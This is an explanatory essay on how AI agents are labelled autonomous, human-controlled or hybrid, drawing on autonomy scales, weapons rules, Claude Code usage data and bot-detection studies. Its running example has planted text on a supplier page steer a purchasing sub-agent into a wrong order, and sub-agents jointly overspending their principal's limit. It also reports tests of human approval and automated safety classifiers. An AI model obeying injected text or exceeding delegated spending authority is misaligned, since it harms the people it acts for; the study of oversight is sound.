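# Classifying AI agents as autonomous, human-controlled or hybrid, and tracking who acted on whose authority

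## What do "autonomous", "human-controlled" and "hybrid" mean, and how are agents sorted today?

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying goods. Companies, regulators and researchers commonly describe these agents as autonomous, human-controlled or a hybrid of the two. Supervision duties, testing requirements and blame for accidents tend to depend on which description is used. Engineers who worked on undersea vehicles, cars and weapons drew up scales of autonomy before language models could act as agents, and current proposals for sorting AI agents borrow from those scales.

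In ordinary use, an agent is human-controlled if a person chooses or approves each important action, and autonomous if it runs without intervention once started. "Hybrid" covers everything in between. A person and a computer may share control by working on the same task at the same time, or trade control by taking turns in sole charge. Designers of undersea manipulators drew this distinction in the 1970s. An agent may also need approval for payments but not for searches. These arrangements are all hybrids, but they differ widely in who decided what.

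### The parties, and one purchase

A model developer trains the AI model at the core of an agent. An operator chooses the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and runs the agent. A user gives the agent a task. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. This is often the user, but if an office assistant types a request on a director's authority, the director is the principal. A sub-agent receives part of a task from another agent. Outside services, such as a supplier's website or a bank, deal with the agent but do not run it.

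A company may fill several of these roles or share one with other companies. For example, separate firms may collect the data, train the model, adapt it and write the software that connects it to tools. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, groups them all as developers because an injured person can rarely tell which of them had control. This grouping helps a claimant, but it is too coarse for finding out what happened, since the firm that trained a model and the firm that gave it access to a payment card made different choices.

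Suppose Dana, a laboratory manager, authorises agent A to spend up to €1,000 on supplies this week. A gives price research to sub-agent B, which may not spend anything, and ordering to sub-agents C and D, which may spend up to €600 each. A third party has planted text on a supplier's page to steer AI agents, an attack known as prompt injection. C reads the text and places a wrong order for €580. D places a correct order for €500.

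Dana's instruction to A is a delegation, which gives another party the right to act on Dana's behalf within stated limits. Those limits, called its scope, set the actions, amounts, resources and period it covers. The sequence from Dana through A to C is a delegation chain. Under the rule of attenuation, each delegation may narrow the scope it received but never widen it. Each of A's delegations follows this rule, since €600 is less than Dana's limit of €1,000. But the two ordering limits add up to €1,200. C and D each stayed within their own limit, yet their orders total €1,080, which is €80 more than Dana allowed.

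The supplier sees only a request to buy. C can support the request with a token, which is signed data that an agent presents to show its identity or authority. A provenance record, if somebody keeps one, lists what each agent did, from which inputs and on whose behalf. Attestation is signed evidence about which software produced a statement and in what environment it ran. It could help show that an entry under C's name came from C's software.

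### Autonomy, capability, authority

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person's involvement. Capability is what the agent can do successfully, and authority is what its principal permits. The three vary independently. B may run on the same model as C and be just as good at placing orders, but it isn't allowed to spend any money. C and D have equal authority, but one of them bought the wrong thing. If Dana told A to ask before every order, the agents would become less autonomous but remain just as capable.

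In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their scheme on the distinction between autonomy and capability. A developer can require a strong agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that has only a calculator but processes figures all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. Authority is also distinct, because an agent may have a working payment tool but no permission to use it.

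Responsibility for something that has gone wrong can mean attribution, accountability or legal liability. Attribution is the factual finding of who set the goal, chose the action, approved it and carried it out. In the €580 order, Dana set the goal, A passed part of it on, and C chose the item under the influence of the planted text and placed the order. If A did not ask Dana first, no person approved it. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an action and bear its consequences. Legal liability is narrower. Interface describes it as legal responsibility for acts or omissions that harm others, often with an obligation to compensate them. Under negligence rules, it depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, which courts usually keep for abnormally dangerous activities, even a careful party can be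 liable. A complete attribution of the order can therefore leave open whether Dana, the operator, the model developer or the supplier owes anyone compensation.

### Scales for machines

Many present-day scales derive from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how a human operator and a computer could divide the control of a vehicle's manipulators and sensors. It set out ten levels, described here in the form that later became standard. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person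 afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts alone and ignores the person.

The ladder measures two things. The steps up to level 6 concern who decides, while levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told. For example, a version of C that reports every purchase is as free to buy as one that reports none. Later schemes pay less attention to reporting, although reports would help anyone who has to reconstruct the €580 order.

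One number for a whole system also hides which part of the work the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In Dana's laboratory, B would rank high on the first two and have no part in the last, while C would rank high on all four. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They first consider the effects on people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills, then the automation's reliability and the consequences of a bad decision. Of the older schemes, this one defines "hybrid" most exactly, as a profile of four settings, but it is also the hardest to print on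 a label.

The driving levels in standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, by contrast became a label that car buyers recognise. They run from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and a person has to take over when alerted. At level 4 the system is still limited to stated conditions, but nobody has to take over. Level 5 removes those limits. J3016 applies the levels to driving features rather than whole cars, so the same car can offer a level 2 feature for city streets and a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. The level in force depends on which feature the driver has switched on. The manufacturer assigns each feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do.

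### A rule for weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, has fewer categories and attaches heavier consequences to them. It classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, meaning the person at the controls. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank.

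A weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides what to hit, even if almost everything else is automatic. It may find and track possible targets, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in by itself. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, though many people would call it a hybrid. Academic writers describe the human as "on" the loop when supervising such a weapon and "in" the loop when selecting the targets.

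The label then determines who must approve the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use. A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes goes through the same review. Exemptions cover purely semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging materiel, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The Department's acquisition guidance must still require officials to document, at both points, why an exemption applies. A substantial change in algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment calls for a new review. These rules do not cover software agents in general, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update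 the directive within 90 days.

### Accounts

Social media researchers classify accounts by whether a person or a program produces their activity. In a 2010 study of Twitter, Zi Chu and colleagues divided accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs", meaning either humans helped by a bot or bots helped by a human. A researcher or a platform assigns the label after the account has been active, usually without the owner's cooperation and with uncertain accuracy. The middle category is again the weak one, because it includes both a shopkeeper who schedules posts for the weekend and a spam network whose owner occasionally types a reply.

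### Levels for AI agents

Proposals for classifying AI agents measure different things. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model picks between branches, chooses a tool and its inputs, and decides whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls systems at that level fully autonomous and argues that nobody should build them. It describes systems that keep some human control as semi-autonomous and considers them a better trade-off. Interface's five levels combine the range of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and its access to outside tools, so the labels reflect capability and permission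 as well as autonomy.

Feng and colleagues look only at the user's role. To show that this role can change while everything else stays the same, they give the same request five times to one agent with one model and one set of tools (a browser, code execution, document writing). The request is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

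At level 1 the user is an operator. The user does the planning and most of the work, and the agent helps on demand. It proposes search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code, but does only what the user has requested or approved. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work. They use "operator" to mean a user in direct control, not the party that configures and runs an agent.

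At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the tasks. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. They work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.

The user of a level 3 agent is a consultant. The agent plans and works for long stretches and asks the user for advice, such as which areas of the literature to examine more closely. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control.

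At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for opinions on it. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or key, or reaches an action that requires consent. The user can list such actions beforehand. Feng and colleagues suggest this level for work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that an inattentive user will approve every request.

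At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent makes all decisions and handles obstacles without help. The user can read an activity log but can influence the agent only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

These levels can differ sharply from those of Mitchell and colleagues. A coding agent that writes a script and runs it only after the user clicks "approve" correctly ranks at or near the top of a scale based on program control, and at level 4 or below on a scale based on the user's role.

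Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. In Dana's laboratory, A is the user of B, C and D. If C has to ask A to confirm every order, C is a level 4 agent with an approver, but no person has seen the order. Even a level 1 agent, whose user is in charge at all times, may have no person involved. Because a level describes only one link of a delegation chain, we would have to know the level of every link up to Dana to call C human-controlled.

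### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent to a third party, which might be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back. The certificate would be attached to the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, through a quicker process if the change was small.

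One proposed way to find an agent's level is an assisted evaluation. A tester gives the agent a set of tasks and a pass mark, at first with no help from a user. If the agent passes, it is level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with a user available to approve actions, then to give advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. The tester then determines the level from logs of the user's involvement.

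The procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. An agent may fail the unaided round because its developer made it wait for consent or because it is bad at the tasks, and the pass mark does not distinguish between these causes. An agent that is bad at the tasks and has no approval step could be rated level 3 and then, in use, never consult anyone. A certificate that states a maximum level of autonomy needs evidence of what stops the agent from exceeding it, and the autonomy case would have to supply that evidence.

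| Scheme | What receives the label | Criterion | Who assigns it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | A task divided between person and computer | What the computer decides, does and reports | Designer or researcher | During design or analysis |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Each of four functions | Degree of automation in that function | Designer | During design |
| SAE J3016 | A driving feature | Who drives, who watches, who takes over, under what conditions | Manufacturer | During design |
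| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon system with all its modes | Who selects the target | Defense Department officials | Before development and again before fielding |
| Human, bot or cyborg | An account | Whether a person or a program produces the activity | Outside researcher or platform | After the activity |
| Mitchell and colleagues | A program built around a model | What the model controls in the program | Developer or analyst | From the design or code |
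| Interface | An agent | Range of tasks, control over when and how, outside access | Courts, insurers or regulators | When they assess a harm or write a rule |
| Feng and colleagues | An agent with given tools and environment | The user's role | Developer, or a third party for a certificate | Before deployment and after a change |

Most of these schemes fix the label before the agent acts. None provides for runtime reclassification, which means changing an agent's classification, and the rules attached to it, while the agent is working. J3016 comes closest because the driver can switch between features, but each feature keeps the level its manufacturer gave it.

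### What the labels are for

Labelling an agent in advance lets people know their duties in advance. Interface takes British law on self-driving cars as its model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, criminal liability for how a car drives in self-driving mode falls on the companies behind the system, not on the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge"). Interface would apply the same principle to AI agents, shifting liability from user to developer as the user's control shrinks. In the summary of its brief, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but in the main text it still rests with the user at that level. Disagreement over a middle level is to be expected, but it is a problem because hybrids fall in the middle, where advance notice would be most useful. Interface also concedes that the British rules were untested, since self-driving cars were not yet in use on British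 roads when it wrote in 2025.

Labels can also influence how agents are designed. Interface argues that if the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard of care, developers would have a reason to build level 3 or 4 agents instead, with user approval for financial transactions. Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels to put together teams of agents. A team made up entirely of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it. They would also focus testing on long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and on the timing of requests for feedback at levels 2 and 3. But they warn that neighbouring levels can carry similar risks. A level 4 agent that can earn money on its own after a single click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

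Finally, a label can draw a line that an inspector can check. Whether an operator selected the target is a factual question, whereas "appropriate human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 also requires, is hard to inspect, and the United States has said that it left the phrase vague on purpose. But examining the machine may not be enough to tell who selects the target. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American firm Anduril, which can execute a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator nevertheless makes the final decision to engage or abort, so a weapon that could be autonomous reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one. An inspector who examined only the drone would put it in the wrong category, because the right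 one depends on the operating procedure and on whether the crew followed it that day.

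## Why does a fixed label stop being true?

The crew of an Altius can change the drone's category by changing who makes the final decision, and a programmer can do much the same to a coding agent with one keystroke. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission before acting by default, but users could turn the requests off. The same model on the same computer could therefore go from close human control to working alone within a day.

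### Users delegate more with practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

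Experienced users approve actions in advance much less often than beginners do, but they step in more often when something goes wrong. Whether they have more or less control therefore depends on which of these two measures is used. Anthropic thinks that users move from approving actions to monitoring them, but acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Changing habits may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Others may have always wanted fewer approval requests but taken a while to change the default.

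The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole cause. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the user base doubled in a few weeks, which changed the mix of users, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Neither explanation involves a change in the agent. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes sooner without being less independent.

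The agent's behaviour affects how much people are involved. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic found that when other companies had built agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

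These data all come from one company's customers. Claude Code's users mostly write software, which they can test before release, and oversight may change more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Claude itself also did much of the classifying. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model. The data are good enough to support that conclusion, because it requires only that people's involvement varies while the model stays the same.

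### Approval without judgement

A click on "approve" is evidence of control only if the user has considered the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This alone is little evidence that they approved without thinking, since most of the requests were probably safe and routine. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they were willing to refuse when a question seemed worth their attention.

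To measure attention, Anthropic needed requests that a user clearly ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

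Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The decline fits the idea that attention wears out, but it doesn't show how any one person's attention changed.

The testers also had no code, customers or employer's data to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be in ordinary work. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being assessed. We therefore can't infer what share of dangerous commands programmers approve in their own projects. But the experiment does establish that a log can record a professional's approval even when that person used little or no judgement in giving it.

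Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a separate classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that a tester had approved, but it allowed 6 that a tester had refused. These figures imply that 110 commands were both approved by a tester and allowed by auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

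Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more out of an agent that rarely stops to ask.

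On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, unless someone had already chosen another setting. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Although the model had not changed, a session that would have needed a person's approval on 13 August could now proceed unless a second program blocked it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so a session can change category without anyone deciding that it should.

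"Human-approved" was already a poor description of many sessions before the switch. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands. Some of these permissions let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely.

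Human control can be meant to prevent damage or to make sure that a person decided on the action. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the automated check is better at preventing damage, but the change of default means that no person decides on the action, however well the check works.

### Different steps, different deciders

A single session can fit two labels even if its settings don't change, because the user may make most of the planning decisions while the agent makes most of the execution decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It counted choices of task, approach and finishing point as planning, and choices of files, code and commands as execution. On average,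 users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

In the average session, therefore, the human made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. The percentages treat all decisions equally, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing to delete a database. They also depend on a model's reading of the transcript and leave out agents that run without a user present.

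The balance also depended on the user's knowledge. The agent took about five actions per instruction from users the classifier rated as novices, and about twelve per instruction from those it rated as experts. A rule that treated long unattended runs as a sign of weak supervision would therefore flag many of the users best able to supervise.

Some steps are also easier to undo than others. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on designing agents for regulated settings, points out that this depends on the action and the tool, not on who approves it. Designers often respond by requiring approval only for risky steps, such as payments. Suppose Dana, the laboratory manager, has to confirm each order but not each search. When C's request for €580 reaches her, she controls the payment, but the planted text has already determined which item C chose. The request might contain nothing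 to make her suspicious.

### An agent as the user

A level based on the user's role does not show whether the user is a person, as when C asks A to confirm an order. The user can also be a person for one request and a program for the next. Feng and colleagues mention a medical agent that takes questions from a chatbot. If a doctor could also question it directly, it would sometimes consult a human expert and sometimes another program, with no change in its design or level.

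Companies that supply models have trouble seeing who is using them. Anthropic could not reliably group separate requests from its business customers into sessions. An agent that seemed to act alone might have had a human reviewer later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic could not observe.

### People behind the automation

Sometimes a label is wrong from the start because the people doing the work are out of sight. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had told investors that Nate used AI to complete online purchases "without human intervention", apart from certain unusual cases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds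 of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. It also alleges that in the autumn of 2021 Nate's engineers built bots to handle some of the orders alongside the contractors.

These were unproven accusations. If they are correct, the service began as human-operated and later became a hybrid, while the company called it autonomous throughout. A customer who pressed "buy" would have had no reason to notice the original falsehood or the later change.

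Driverless taxis use people in a more limited way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

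Waymo classes the system as SAE level 4, and the incident does not prove that label wrong. The SAE standard, J3016, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice, and here the car was still doing the driving. But the label doesn't help locate the mistake. The system sent a person a question about the signals, the person gave the wrong answer, and the system acted on it.

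Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's software can reject an assistant's advice. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With so few assistants, it is implausible that they were secretly driving the cars, but the ratio does not measure how often their advice changes what a car does.

For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles how often their remote assistants intervened. All seven used such assistants, and all refused to say. The assistants' role also differed between companies. Tesla, for instance, allowed its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, so two services that are both called driverless may give people quite different powers.

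The companies dispute that the missing number matters. The trucking company Aurora told the senator that its remote staff could only advise, and that a truck would remain safe if they failed to respond (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo argued, in a letter the senator published in the same collection, that a raw count of requests would mislead because the car resolves the vast majority before an assistant replies. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a count of the cases in which an answer arrived and the car followed it. Such a count would be more useful for judging how far the service depends on people.

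### Proposals to give up fixed levels

Engineers objected to levels of autonomy well before the present generation of agents. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of such levels that the Department of Defense had paid for. The Board called the levels "counter-productive" for design and recommended that the Department abandon them. It thought the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy, so the recommendation was not an attempt to restrain it.

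Its main criticism was that levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a drone may need a person for one function while the computer handles another, so it can be at several levels at once. This division of work may change as the weather worsens or a new target appears.

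The Board proposed that designers ask which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and which of these a computer could share. Designers would also trace how that allocation changes from launch to return, and identify the trade-offs of each use of automation, such as when software tuned to expected conditions fails in unexpected ones. This gives a designer much more to work with than a number from one to ten, but it is less useful to a regulator because it doesn't specify when an extra duty begins.

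To keep such points, *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes tracking three dimensions of a system. Decision authority is who makes the decisions in practice, not what a principal has permitted. Process autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention or supervision. Accountability is how responsibility for decisions and outcomes is spread among the parties, including the means of challenging a decision or obtaining redress.

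A system's process autonomy and decision authority can change separately. A bank's program might monitor transactions without supervision but only flag suspected fraud for a person to review, which would give it high autonomy and low authority. If the bank then let the program decline payments, its authority would rise while its autonomy stayed much the same. Authority can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Clinicians who rarely overrule an advisory system have in effect handed it the decision, though it may still count as a source of advice under the hospital's accountability rules.

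Categories would then be thresholds on these dimensions. One threshold is where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another is where a system stops recommending and starts deciding. Crossing a threshold would call for different oversight, such as statistical audits or a stronger power to override.

Engin and Hand admit that the difficulty is measurement. They suggest that a hospital could track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. The equivalent figure for Claude Code is the 3% of permission requests that users refuse. In both cases, a low rate may mean that the system is usually right or that nobody is checking. Telling the two apart takes something like Anthropic's planted commands, where the right answer is known in advance, and this would be much harder to arrange in a hospital. Their paper argues from examples and does not test the method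 on a working system, so we don't yet know whether it is practical.

### How much of the label survives?

One reply is that autonomy is a design decision. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user. On that definition, a user who stops reading the requests makes the supervision worse but doesn't change the agent's autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* likewise treats levels of autonomy as controls that designers build into a workflow, with set points for review.

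The reply works where the software enforces the limit. If a developer builds an agent that cannot pay without a confirmation, that description stays true however careless the user becomes. The reply works less well for a product with several modes, because the developer sets the range and the user chooses within it. A design limit also does not show whether the person who confirmed a payment understood it. Design limits are therefore a sound basis for the developer's duties but a weak one for deciding afterwards who chose what.

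Another reply is that law needs thresholds. A company must be able to find out whether it needs a licence, an audit or a human supervisor, and placing its agent somewhere along three dimensions does not answer that. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 scheme for rating agents that companies build for their own use, cites the driving levels as proof that a scale can support regulation. It adopts the five user roles and requires stricter controls at the higher levels.

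Autonomy is a matter of degree, so the boundaries between categories are a matter of choice, but that is no reason to reject categories. Engin and Hand largely agree. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale but still have to accept or refuse each one, and they move the cut-off when the economy changes. Doctors divide the continuous body mass index at 25 and 30. Engin and Hand would keep the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act as a baseline and use the dimensions to adjust oversight within them. They also warn that categories that change too often would react to noise and leave companies unsure of their duties.

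What a threshold requires matters as much as whether one exists. Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the product that such laws would slow down, but the results with the testers support its argument. A mandatory click might identify someone to blame, but that person would often have barely looked at what they approved.

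Most of the objections rule out only a permanent label for a whole system. If users change how much they delegate, a label can apply to a single session and include a time. If different parties make the planning and execution decisions, each function can have its own label, much as Parasuraman and colleagues graded functions separately. Where agents use other agents, each link in the chain can have its own label. In the Nate case, "human-operated" would, on the prosecutors' account, have been accurate for most of the period, so the problem was the lack of an inspection rather than the use of categories.

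The school bus incident is harder to classify, because dividing the trip into shorter periods does not help. The car requested advice, a person gave the wrong answer and the car drove on, all within a single manoeuvre. Calling the manoeuvre autonomous leaves out the person's error, and calling it human-controlled leaves out the system's decision to follow the advice. "Hybrid" is correct but also covers many arrangements in which the error would lie elsewhere. None of the three labels is adequate, but a list of who did each part would be accurate.

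Even a label on a single action can mislead if the person approved the action without judgement. "Approved by a person" was formally true of the dangerous command in 910 of the 1,053 test sessions. No narrower category fixes this, because the person's attention is missing, and software can record only signs of it, such as the text on the screen and the number of seconds before the click.

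## Can an outside observer tell whether a person or the agent acted?

An agent's operator can look up its settings and log, but outsiders usually can't. When C orders €580 of supplies, Dana's supplier sees page visits, clicks and their times, but can't see whether Dana confirmed the order on her own screen. Researchers have tried to infer from such traces whether a person or a program was acting, relying heavily on timing.

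In 2010, Zi Chu and colleagues built a classifier to sort Twitter accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs, drawing on measurements of more than 500,000 accounts. One part measured how unpredictable the intervals between an account's tweets were, because a program on a timer tends to post more regularly than a person. Other parts checked the text for spam and examined properties of the account, such as how often it posted links, and a final step combined the results. The researchers trained the classifier on accounts they had sorted by eye, so the labels it learned from were themselves outsiders' judgements.

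Later classifiers used many more signals but still made mistakes. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer, which social scientists often used to count bots, on 4,134 accounts already verified as human or automated. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, they report that it misclassified people as bots and bots as people, and that its scores varied over three months, so an account's category could change.

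### Measuring regularity on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a social network for AI agents only. Every account was supposed to be a bot, so the question was whether a person had told the bot what to post. Within days, accounts were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Some commentators took this behavior as a sign of emerging machine intelligence, but Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of it.

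OpenClaw, the open-source program that runs Moltbook's agents, wakes each agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it would make those intervals less regular.

Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Suppose an account posts at intervals of 4, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.04. Suppose another account posts at intervals of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. The mean is 5 hours and the standard deviation about 5.5 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.1. Li classified accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and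 the rest as ambiguous.

Li applied this to 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

The autonomous share also depended on the period. It was 9.2% around the end of January and 47.9% a few days later. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, some accounts were no longer classified as autonomous because they had looked regular only over the shorter period.

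### Other explanations for the timing

A heartbeat makes an agent check the site regularly, but the agent may not post every time. Suppose it checks every half hour and posts at random after one check in eight, or every four hours on average. The coefficient of variation for random choices like this is the square root of one minus the chance of posting, here about 0.94. That puts the agent near the top of Li's ambiguous range even though nobody has intervened. If it also posts more on days when the site is busy, it could easily pass 1.0 and count as human-influenced.

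*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a heartbeat interval of half an hour, whereas Li gives a minimum of four hours. The two accounts may be based on different versions of Moltbook's instructions, which changed six times in 40 days.

The two papers also interpret the same measure in opposite ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March and found that 99 were irregular. They took this as a sign of automation because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. More than a quarter of the intervals between actions were shorter than a second, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Their figures include comments, which Li left out, and their cut-off for "irregular" was 0.7, so the results aren't directly comparable. A person may have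 started each burst, but a high coefficient isn't enough to show that a person was writing.

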